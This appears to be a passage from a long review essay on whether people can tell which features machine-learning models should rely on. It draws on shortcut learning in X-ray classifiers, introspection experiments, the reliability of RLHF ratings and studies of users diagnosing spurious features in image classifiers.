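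But an unfamiliar pattern may also be an artefact, something that the method of observation regularly produces. For example, you could use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the sun was, even though there was no bright disc in front of the trees. Buckner thinks some non-robust features could be artefacts too. They would predict correctly, but for a reason that has as much to do with the network as with the animals. If Gorton and Lewis are right about superposition, at least part of what an attacker exploits is probably an artefact of this kind.

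An artefact can still be useful once we know where it comes from. When engineers describe a signal with sudden jumps as a sum of smooth waves, the sum overshoots near each jump. The overshoot would help a doctor time a heartbeat, but it could be dangerous if someone used the same curve to set a pacemaker's voltage.

To tell real patterns from artefacts, Buckner proposes that researchers classify the features that networks use and find out which designs and settings produce each kind. They could also borrow triangulation from sociology, which means studying the same question with several imperfect methods and trusting an answer more when it recurs. If very different networks find the same feature, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. But it is hard to know how different the methods have to be. Ilyas and colleagues seemed to have triangulated their result by getting it with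 several network designs, but all of those networks learned from labels. When Li and colleagues also varied the way of learning, the features lost most of their usefulness.

### Knees and chess

None of these experiments shows that an unexpected feature is useful for anything beyond labelling photographs. A study of knee pain comes closer. Doctors usually judge knee osteoarthritis by the grade a radiologist gives the X-ray, on a scale from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something in the knee that the grade doesn't reflect.

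Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, trained a network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported, rather than the grade a radiologist would give. Comparing patients with the same radiologist's grade reduced the gap in pain between Black and white patients by 9%, while comparing patients with the same network prediction reduced it by 43%.

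This suggests that the X-rays contain signs of pain that the standard grade leaves out. Training a network to copy the radiologists would not have pushed it to learn these signs. Pierson and colleagues also found that the improvement depended on having a diverse set of patients in the training data.

Another possible explanation is that the network identified patients' race. Later research found that networks can often do this from medical images, and a network that did so here could predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees. To rule this out, researchers need to check that the predictions also track pain among patients of the same race, or between the two knees of one patient. The prediction alone doesn't show which feature of the knee it depends on.

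In chess it is easier to tell whether an unfamiliar idea works. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched its internal representations for concepts that people might not know. They kept a concept only if it seemed to be missing from a collection of human games and a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples.

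Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves for those positions, all four found more of its moves in a new set. Some of the ideas went against the usual advice, for example by giving up material for a long-term advantage that is hard to see. Four players is a very small sample, and practice may account for part of the improvement. Still, these were some of the most expert human players, and they were learning which features of a position matter from a program trained without grandmasters' input.

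### Recognizing the hospital

Trusting unfamiliar features in the same way would have been a serious mistake with chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained networks on images from two American hospital systems. About 34% of one system's images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the other's. They measured success by the chance that a network gave a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

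The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which system an image came from. This information was useful because ranking patients by hospital system alone would have scored 0.861.

They then varied how common pneumonia was in the training images. When it was equally common in both systems, the network did about as well at the third hospital as at the first two. When they made it ten times as common in one system as in the other, the network did better on new images from those two systems but not on images from the third hospital. This is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

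Networks for detecting COVID-19 had the same problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, studied networks whose training images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. The networks relied partly on markings at the edge of the image and on the patient's position, and they did much worse on images from elsewhere.

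A radiologist would rightly have rejected the hospital's markings, but might also have rejected whatever the knee network found, and many chess coaches would have rejected some of AlphaZero's moves. Expert opinion of the features therefore doesn't separate the good cases from the bad ones. Separating them took a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the feature, such as the pain of patients the network had not seen, the results of chess games, or X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital.

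Some of these checks are more demanding than others. The pneumonia network also did well on patients it had not seen, as long as they came from the same hospitals. The patients in the knee study all came from one large American project, so a test on a different population would make its result more convincing. This problem doesn't arise for chess programs, because the rules of chess are the same everywhere.

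Testing a network at a new hospital may not expose a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warn that the shortcut can keep working there, for instance if staff at both hospitals position very sick patients in the same way. A good test has to break the particular link that the network may be using, as Zech and colleagues did when they changed how common pneumonia was. Someone first has to suspect that link, and a person who knows how hospitals take X-rays is more likely to do so.

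### Who chose the outcome?

People also had to decide what each system should predict. Pierson and colleagues chose pain over the radiologist's grade, which was a judgement about what matters in a knee. It seems a good one, since patients usually see a doctor because their knees hurt. The data also came from people, because the only measure of pain was what patients reported. Radiologists therefore no longer had authority over the features, but the study still relied on patients as the authority on the result.

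The chess case depends on people less directly. People decided that checkmate wins, but their opinions of a concept don't affect who wins a game. However, the test with the grandmasters counted a move as right if AlphaZero preferred it, which treats the program as the ground truth. AlphaZero's record makes this reasonable in most positions, though evidence that the grandmasters went on to win more games would be more convincing.

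Human judgement is part of the X-ray test. The pneumonia labels came from radiologists' reports, so the check at the third hospital compared the network's predictions with what radiologists there had written. It could expose a network that recognized hospitals, but not an error that radiologists make everywhere. Ilyas and colleagues also depend on human judgement, since the correct label for a test photograph is the one people gave it. Their patterns help predict what a person would call the animal, even though no person could see them.

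So people chose the outcome in every case, but that choice was mostly an answer to the value question. After choosing, they could discover that a feature they had never noticed mattered, or that one they trusted didn't. They could also choose the wrong outcome. A clinic deciding who should get a new knee, for example, may care more about how much the operation would help each patient than about how much pain they are in now. Some patients in severe pain might gain little from surgery, and a network that predicted their pain perfectly would still put them near the top of the list.

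## How reliable are people's reports of what they want and why?

The knee study relied on patients' reports of how much their knees hurt, but not on their opinions about what was wrong with the joint. Someone who teaches a robot which features matter has to give both kinds of answer. The woman with the laptop must say which routes she likes and what she likes about them. Her second answer is a claim about her own mind, and it answers the diagnostic question for a person instead of a model. She could get it wrong even if nobody knows better than she does whether she likes a route.

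### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it.

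Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a judgment by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. The weave of a stocking is a more plausible cause than its place on a table. If so, people would credit causes that had no effect and miss ones that did. In another of their experiments, students watched a documentary while someone ran a power saw in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one.

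If people explain their judgments by working out what plausibly influenced them, a stranger should be able to explain those judgments equally well. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read an application for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant in four ways and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other women, who had not seen the application, guessed how such details would influence them. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

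| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the outsiders were right about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem clever. On the other judgments, the readers made much the same mistakes as people who had read nothing. The overall pattern is striking, but the exact values are rough because each correlation rests on only five details.

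Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess. This is a demanding test for the claim that people are uniquely equipped to tell a robot what they care about. If a user says she dislikes a route because it passes over her laptop, she is probably right, but a designer who knew about the laptop could have guessed that.

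They do accept that people know their own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They doubt only that people can see the process that led to an evaluation.

### Objections, and a sleight of hand

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. They also acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. The effect also varies. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people favored the middle of a row when choosing chairs, chewing gum or pictures.

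Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that an effect of this kind shows up only when researchers compare many people, so it is unfair to expect any one person to report it. Without any bias, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right. Those 13 would have been correct to say that position made no difference to them, but nobody can tell which shoppers they were.

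The shoppers may also have reported part of the process accurately. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people brought to the task a habit of looking around before choosing, which would favor whatever they examined last. If so, a shopper who said that the last pair seemed best described her impression accurately without knowing what had produced it. The stockings were identical, so she had no good reason to find. Something similar could happen when a robot asks its user to compare two routes that hardly differ.

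In a later experiment, individuals gave reasons for their choices that could not have been theirs. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph to look at while they explained their choice. For three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected.

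Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% when everything they said in interviews afterwards is counted. They noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found a similar result with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when they had chosen cinnamon-apple jam and then tasted bitter grapefruit.

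Participants explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the real ones. Someone who had picked a blonde woman but was shown a dark-haired one might say he liked her dark hair. But others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph now in front of them.

The experiment shows that people can fluently and confidently give a reason that played no part in their choice. If a robot replayed the wrong route and asked a user why she had preferred it, she might well give a sensible answer. But the choices in the experiment had no consequences, and people would surely notice a swap in a choice as important as a house. The experiment also doesn't show that the reasons people give for their real choices are false.

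### What experts say they weigh

Experts who make the same kind of judgment every day might know better how they make it. Psychologists have tested this by comparing the weights experts say they give different pieces of information with the weights that best explain their decisions.

Suppose a stockbroker scores companies on growth and earnings, and says that both count equally. A researcher collects the broker's ratings of many companies and looks for the formula that fits them best, which turns out to be

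rating = 6 × growth + 2 × earnings

An extra point of growth then moves the rating three times as far as an extra point of earnings, so the real split is 75% to 25% instead of 50% to 50%. (The numbers are invented.) The method works only if the companies vary enough. If every company's growth score equaled its earnings score, 4 × growth + 4 × earnings would fit just as well, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the broker was wrong.

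Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind in 1971, most of them on stockbrokers or on clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from personality tests. They concluded that experts had poor insight into their own weights, and that every study able to compare stated with actual weights had found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson read the same studies more favorably, since nearly all of them found at least some match between the two. But they point out that brokers and psychologists learn in training what to look for, so a broker might state the right weights by remembering the training, without any self-knowledge. They propose asking another broker what weights he uses, and checking whether his answer predicts the first broker's decisions as well as the first broker's own answer does.

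Robyn Dawes argued in "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979) that people are good at choosing which variables to look at and at knowing whether more of each is better or worse, but much worse at combining the variables into a single judgment. He showed that a formula that gives every variable the same weight often predicts outcomes, such as how well students will do, better than experts who have the same information. Even a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgments tends to beat the expert, probably because it applies the weights the same way every time.

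This is perhaps the best evidence for asking people for features. It even suggests that the older method in robotics assigned the work backwards, since a designer listed the features and the user's feedback set the weights. But the judges in these studies were mostly trained, in fields where people had already learned which variables were worth recording. They were also predicting something in the world, so the finding bears more on the causal question than on what a person wants. It provides little evidence about features that nobody has thought to record, such as the crack in the mug.

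### When people do know their reasons

Recent work gives a more favorable picture of self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that older studies did a poor job of measuring how well people know the weights they give to different attributes. Those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them together, whereas people often use shortcuts, such as looking only at the attribute they care about most. The studies also relied mostly on small groups of undergraduates whose choices had no consequences.

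Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices between two rental homes or two movies, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants in the movie study later had to watch the trailer for a movie they had chosen. After making their choices, all participants stated how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, with and without the shortcuts, and compared the best-fitting weights with the stated ones. Only 40% of participants had weighed all the attributes the way the older studies assumed.

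The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of movies. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, so they could report their weights accurately just by naming it. Excluding them and their counterparts in the movie study lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The shortcuts they reported were only fairly weakly related to the ones that fitted their choices, with standardized slopes between 0.22 and 0.27. Dawes was asking a different question, how well people predict outcomes, but in both cases people handled the individual attributes better than the way they combine.

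Morris and colleagues also compared participants with outside observers. They paid the observers for accuracy and showed them all of a participant's choices, which is far more information than the outsiders in the job application study had. The participants still described their own choices more accurately than the observers did, and they did better than a group of decision scientists had predicted. This is good evidence that people have some direct knowledge of why they choose as they do, at least in choices like these.

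The two lines of research can be reconciled. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when the real influences are noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. Morris and colleagues showed people nine plausible attributes a hundred times and then asked about those nine, but not about influences such as which side of the screen an option was on. So we have reason to trust the woman when she chooses among many routes and then says how much tilt, height and closeness to the laptop mattered. We have less reason to trust her if she has to list the features herself, especially if what bothers her is something she wouldn't think of as a property of the route, such as the sound of the motor.

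### Answers without opinions

In the cases so far, the person had a preference, and only her explanation of it was in doubt. But some people answer questions about what they want even when they have no preference.

In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same Americans' answers in interviews several years apart. Many of them changed sides on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Their first and last answers matched about as closely as answers from neighboring interviews did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the first and last answers would have matched less closely. The pattern is what we would expect if a few people held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be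 helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who do have opinions. If someone isn't sure what "leave to private business" covers, they may interpret it differently each time they are asked. This objection also comes up with ratings of AI systems, where the questions are often at least as vague.

Another possibility, which Paul Slovic described in "The Construction of Preference" (1995), is that people often have no ready-made ranking of their options and build one when asked, out of whatever the question brings to mind. Offered bets like a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $80, many people prefer to play the safer one but put a higher price on the riskier one, probably because a question about price draws attention to the prize. Wording can have a similar effect, as when people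 respond differently to an operation if told that its survival rate is 90% than if told that its death rate is 10%.

A robot that asks its user to compare two routes and then to rate each with a number could therefore learn opposite preferences from the same person on the same morning, even if she answers both questions carefully. Answering may have helped to settle what she wants, as in Baker's account of desire, but here the result depends on which question she is asked.

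### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to language models in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its answers. Ghafouri and colleagues complain that the field has worked hard on how to combine these ratings but has rarely checked whether they express preferences at all. They sort the ratings into four types.

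- A non-attitude is a rating from someone with no preference to express. It carries no information about what people value, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but it may not hold in another context, so developers should ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously.
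- A measurement artifact comes from the rating process, for example when someone misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer. Developers should fix the process or screen the people who do the rating.
- A genuine preference reflects a person's real values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled. Developers should train on it.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for examples in PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored language models' answers. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a model's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers class this as a non-attitude, because they can't think of any preference that would explain the scores. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role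 model. This looks like a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference, and 4 as artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's message. They included only cases where people had contradicted themselves, so the low count of genuine preferences doesn't mean that such preferences are rare.

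The classification also depends heavily on what the researchers found plausible. All 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk came out as non-attitudes, which they offer as evidence that the types are meaningful. But they recognize a non-attitude by the lack of any plausible basis for a preference, so the result is close to true by definition. People in PRISM also often scored several models' answers side by side, so someone might reasonably give the same greeting a low score next to a warmer one and a high score next to a rude one.

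The frequency of inconsistency is harder to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues report that a typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. But the researchers selected pairs by the similarity of the users' messages, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs they examined more closely also had the same answer from the model. In the other pairs, people may have scored the two answers differently because one was better. The total number of similar pairs in PRISM is also uncertain, because the researchers report 683 in the main text and 43,933 in an appendix, at the same threshold.

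### Two ways to ask about a reactor

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing. In 16.7% of cases, a person rated the two requests in a pair more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate the boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

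The reactor example is convincing, but another pair is less so. One request asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps and doesn't include that condition. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers say that a request should count as less harmful if the person says they want to avoid harm. By that rule, the two requests aren't equivalent, and people who rated them differently may have been reading carefully. One researcher made all of these judgments, as acknowledged in the paper.

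The paper's most prominent claim is that removing the most inconsistent people reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves the average rating by 13.2 points. To identify those people, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = (variance of her ratings within the theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings)

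Variance measures how spread out the ratings are. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores requests on the same theme alike, which the researchers take as a sign of stable preferences. They take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But requests on the same theme can differ widely. Suppose five requests about animals range from a vet's question to a plan for torture. Someone who scores all five at 80 has a variance of zero and a ratio of zero. Someone who considers each request and gives scores of 0, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a variance of 1,184. If her ratings on other themes are equally spread out, her ratio will be about 1, and she will look as if she has no opinion. The ratio therefore can't distinguish someone who answers at random from someone who pays attention to the details.

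The reported size of the effect also needs careful reading. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five people and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The paper doesn't explain how it gets from these numbers to 18.6%. PluriHarms has 150 requests according to its creators, so 17 would be about 11%, and only the sum of 17 and 11 comes close to the published figure.

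None of this makes the underlying worry go away. The more consistent half, by this measure, rated requests as more harmful, so the choice of whom to listen to affects the verdict. People's age, politics, education and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't solve the problem by hiring a different sort of person. Whether filtering people in this way produces a better reward model is, as Ghafouri and colleagues say, an open question. (What unreliable ratings do to a trained model is the subject of a later section.)

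They expect people's ratings to be fairly trustworthy when one answer is clearly better and everyone understands the question the same way, and they don't think preferences are always illusory or that developers should give up on human feedback. A preference is more likely to be real if it stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related views. A weak preference can also be worth learning. If someone picks the same answer in 75% of contexts, other considerations may just outweigh that preference in the remaining 25%.

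Checking whether people's answers are stable can be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their earlier answers. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. But repetition won't reveal that someone always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "comforting", because they will give the same wrong sort of answer every time.

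### Inconsistent people and people who disagree

A single rating from each person doesn't show whether people are unsure of themselves or disagree with one another. Suppose the woman and her colleague each rate the same route twice on a scale from 0 to 100. In one case, she gives it 20 both times and he gives it 80 both times. In another, each of them gives it 20 once and 80 once. The average is 50 and the variance is 900 in both cases, but all of the variance comes from differences between the two people in the first case and from changes in each person's own ratings in the second.

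A robot that averages the two people's answers would learn 50 in both offices. In the first office, neither person holds that view, and asking them again will only confirm that they disagree. In the second, 50 may be a reasonable guess until the two have made up their minds.

Research on labelling has often treated such disagreement as a defect. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against this in "Truth Is a Lie" (2015), drawing partly on work in which many people labelled the same medical sentences. When asked whether a sentence says that antibiotics treat typhus, people mostly agree if it calls antibiotics the first treatment for the disease. They disagree more if it says that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus because antibiotics were scarce during a war. Even careful people can disagree in this way. Their disagreement shows that the sentence only hints at the answer,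 and a majority vote would discard that information.

Barbara Plank's "The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation" (2022) argues more broadly that people may label the same item differently because a question has several acceptable answers or because the answer depends on a person's point of view. Plank prefers the term "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that someone must be wrong. In such cases, treating only one label as correct affects both training and evaluation, since a model loses points for an answer that many people would accept.

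This argument is much stronger for values than for facts, since a robot shouldn't preserve a false belief about spills out of respect for diversity. But labels rarely show whether people disagree about facts or values. A rating of harm, for instance, depends both on what the person thinks would happen and on how much they would mind.

Filtering out inconsistent people can also filter out a point of view. In PluriHarms, people with high inconsistency ratios were also more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a bias that unstable ratings introduce. But if some of those people had high ratios because they judged each request on its details, the filter would exclude people who think fewer requests are harmful by treating them as having no real opinion.

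Even one person's ratings may seem inconsistent when they aren't. The woman might rate a low route across the table at 20 on Monday and 80 on Friday because her laptop was on the table on Monday and in her bag on Friday. A robot without a feature for the laptop would represent the two routes identically and treat the different scores as a sign that she doesn't know what she wants.

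## Can people spot the features a model wrongly relies on?

People seem to have some direct knowledge of why they make their own choices, but not of why a robot acts as it does. When the robot arm carries a mug over the keyboard for the first time, its owner sees only the route and has to guess whether the missing mat, the new mug or the sunlight on the laptop's screen caused the change.

### The glass mug

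Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, claim that end users are "uniquely positioned" to recognize which concepts are relevant to the task they want done. (A concept here is a feature that people can name, such as the color of a cup.) But they say people are bad at finding the feature that made a model fail. In their example, a household robot saw only ceramic and metal mugs in the factory, and it crashes when its owner asks for her glass mug. If the robot crashed into the coffee table, she would find it hard to tell whether the mug or the table caused the crash.

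Their method gives her something to compare. She first shows the robot the right behaviour once. A program then edits the scene in different ways, runs the robot's controller in each version, and looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot act as she did:

minimize the number of concepts changed, subject to |aₜ − hₜ| < ε at every step t

Here aₜ is the robot's action in the edited scene, hₜ is her action in the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed. If changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough, she sees the failure next to a simulated success with a ceramic mug, which the researchers call a counterfactual demonstration. She then says whether the material should matter. If she says it shouldn't, the program copies her demonstration with every other material available to it and retrains the robot on the copies.

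In a pilot study, five people had to pick the relevant concepts from a list for tasks in which a simulated arm moved objects around a table. They saw no counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two chose too many concepts, such as the colors of both objects for "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three chose too few. For "put it on the blue pan", they picked the target's color but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the target could be anything but a pan.

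Peng and colleagues scored the answers against the concepts that the instruction depended on, and "the blue pan" depends on color and shape however the robot works. Those three people therefore had trouble spelling out what an instruction implied, though Peng and colleagues take their answers as a sign that people can't tell why a robot fails. The pilot is some evidence against the claim that users are uniquely placed to say what is relevant, but five people with five tasks each are too few to settle the matter.

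### What the counterfactual gave away

In the main study, 20 participants each did 12 tasks, which came from two simple navigation games and the simulated arm, whose world contained 29 shapes and 81 colors. Participants watched a robot fail and chose the object and property they thought had caused the failure, or answered "none" if the cause wasn't on the list. They also said whether that property should matter to the goal. The researchers compared these answers with those people gave after seeing a counterfactual.

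People identified the cause significantly more accurately with the counterfactual in all three settings, and the improvement was largest for the arm, which had the most possible answers. Peng and colleagues call the design "between-subject", which normally means that different people saw the two versions, but their description of the procedure suggests that the same people answered first without the counterfactual and then with it. If so, some of the improvement could come from having a second try, and their statistical test, which assumes independent answers, would overstate how certain the result is.

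The counterfactual also revealed most of the answer. It differed from the failed scene in as few concepts as possible, so people could find the cause by comparing the two. The program had already found the cause by changing concepts until the robot's behaviour changed. Seeing the result of such an experiment helps a user but doesn't make her an authority on what the model relies on.

Some of the researchers' other choices also made the task easier than it would be in a kitchen. They supplied the list of concepts, so nobody had to think of a feature. If the real cause was a crack in the mug, which wasn't on the list, the robot's owner could at best have answered "none". The demonstrations came from an "oracle", a program that already knew the right behaviour. A real user might give a clumsy demonstration that matched the robot's actions in the wrong edited scene. The counterfactual would then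 point her to the wrong concept.

The experimenters also assigned the goals, such as "go to the blue object", so they knew whether color mattered. When the concept mattered to the goal, people said so 79% of the time. They gave significantly different answers when it didn't matter, so they were clearly taking the goal into account. Because participants worked from assigned goals, the study can't establish Peng and colleagues' conclusion that people have preferences that a task description leaves out.

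The 79% figure measures how well people apply someone else's goal, so it is only weak evidence on the value question. In the other 21% of cases, they accepted a change that the goal ruled out. A robot that trusted such an answer would learn to ignore color when its user wanted the blue object. People might do better with their own goals, but then the experimenters would have no independent way to check the answers.

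### Voting on band aids and matchsticks

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, divided the work similarly for photographs, with a network supplying the features and people judging them. They used an adversarially trained network because the internal features of such networks often correspond to things people recognize. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five features that contributed most to the network's choice of that class, which gave them 1,160 class-feature pairs.

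Five crowd workers judged each pair. They saw the five photographs in which the feature was most active, heatmaps of where it was active, versions of the photographs that exaggerated it, and a definition of the class with three examples. They then said whether the feature showed part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The researchers classed the feature as spurious if most of the workers chose a separate object or the background. This happened for 160 pairs (14%), including fingers for the class "band aid".

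Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes. Workers voted 468 of the 3,840 class-feature pairs spurious (12%), including all five features in 15 classes. Verdicts on the same feature could differ by class. Mountains, for example, counted as spurious for the alpine ibex but not for volcanoes.

These figures show how people voted, and nobody checked the votes against an independent answer. The majority vote defines the right answer, so it cannot turn out to be wrong. Singla and colleagues ran a second study, which validated 95% of the pairs, but it only tested whether the heatmaps kept marking the same thing across more photographs. That could confirm that a feature responds to fingers, but not that fingers are irrelevant to band aids. Even on this easier question, the spurious features did worse than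 the others, at 87% compared with 96%.

The workers said only what a feature showed, not whether a network should rely on it. The researchers' definition then classed the feature as spurious if it tends to appear with an object without being part of it. Singla and colleagues mention a case where this definition can mislead. A flame isn't part of a matchstick, but it can be so bright that it hides the stick, and then it may be the best evidence that a matchstick is there.

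Singla and Feizi could test which features an ordinary network relied on without asking workers to vote. They added noise to different parts of the photographs and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. For drakes (male ducks), noise over any of the spurious features lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while noise over any other feature lowered it by less than 5%. To recognize drakes, the network was relying mostly on things the workers had judged not to be part of the duck.

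In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) use the same 5,000 votes but describe what people contribute more carefully. They say nobody can anticipate which patterns a network will learn from a million photographs, since people can't take in even a thousand at once. But once people are shown the patterns, they can decide which ones the network should ignore.

They also show, for contrast, the photographs of a class in which a feature is least active. For otters, one end of the ranking shows rippling water and the other shows otters on land. This can reveal things that heatmaps miss. Singla and Feizi had warned that their method might not find features without a location in the image, such as race. When Wang and colleagues ranked celebrity photographs by features that predicted hair color, the people at one end appeared to be of a different race from those at the other.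 They believe they were the first to report this bias in the collection.

### Describing mistakes in words

In Lee, Lam and colleagues' *Clarify* (2024), people had to come up with the feature themselves. Twenty-six non-experts examined classifiers for Waterbirds and CelebA. The screen showed photographs of one class, with those the classifier got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right. Participants then completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

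CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, sorted the photographs by how well they fitted the phrase. People saw how well this order separated the classifier's errors from its correct answers, and could try again. To retrain the classifier, a program then measured its average error separately on photographs that fitted the phrase and on those that didn't, and reduced whichever was larger. The classifier could no longer do well by being accurate on only one group.

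People spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table gives accuracy on the group that each classifier handled worst.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary, with the classes balanced | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| With a phrase from a non-expert (average) | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| With a phrase from the best non-expert | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| With group labels for the images | 81.3% | 89.2% |

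This is a good result for a few minutes' work, but overall accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.0% with ordinary training to an average of 84.1% with people's phrases. The figures also use only each person's best-performing phrase, and identifying it requires the group labels that the method is meant to replace. A real user would have to choose a phrase using only the score on the screen.

Many of the phrases named a feature the model wrongly relied on. For Waterbirds, people wrote "forest", "trees" and "water", and for CelebA many wrote "men", who are rare among the blond people in that dataset. Others wrote "birds", "teeth" or "signs". For some people, the phrase that worked best on CelebA was "smiles", "glasses" or "white backgrounds", so better accuracy doesn't prove that the person found the link with gender.

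Lee and colleagues also credit participants with finding a new spurious correlation, because several noticed errors on "dirty blonde" and bleached hair. But the classifier is supposed to predict hair color, and dark blond hair may be hard to tell from brown. Participants were asked on screen where the model fails, and people can answer that correctly without learning which feature it relies on.

The researchers say some people wrote descriptions that were too generic and others noticed only very obvious things, such as a large object. They used the tool themselves on ImageNet and found 31 more groups of difficult photographs, including sliding doors on cars. Retraining with their own descriptions raised accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7%. Because the researchers are experts, the 26 participants are a better guide to how well ordinary users would do with the tool.

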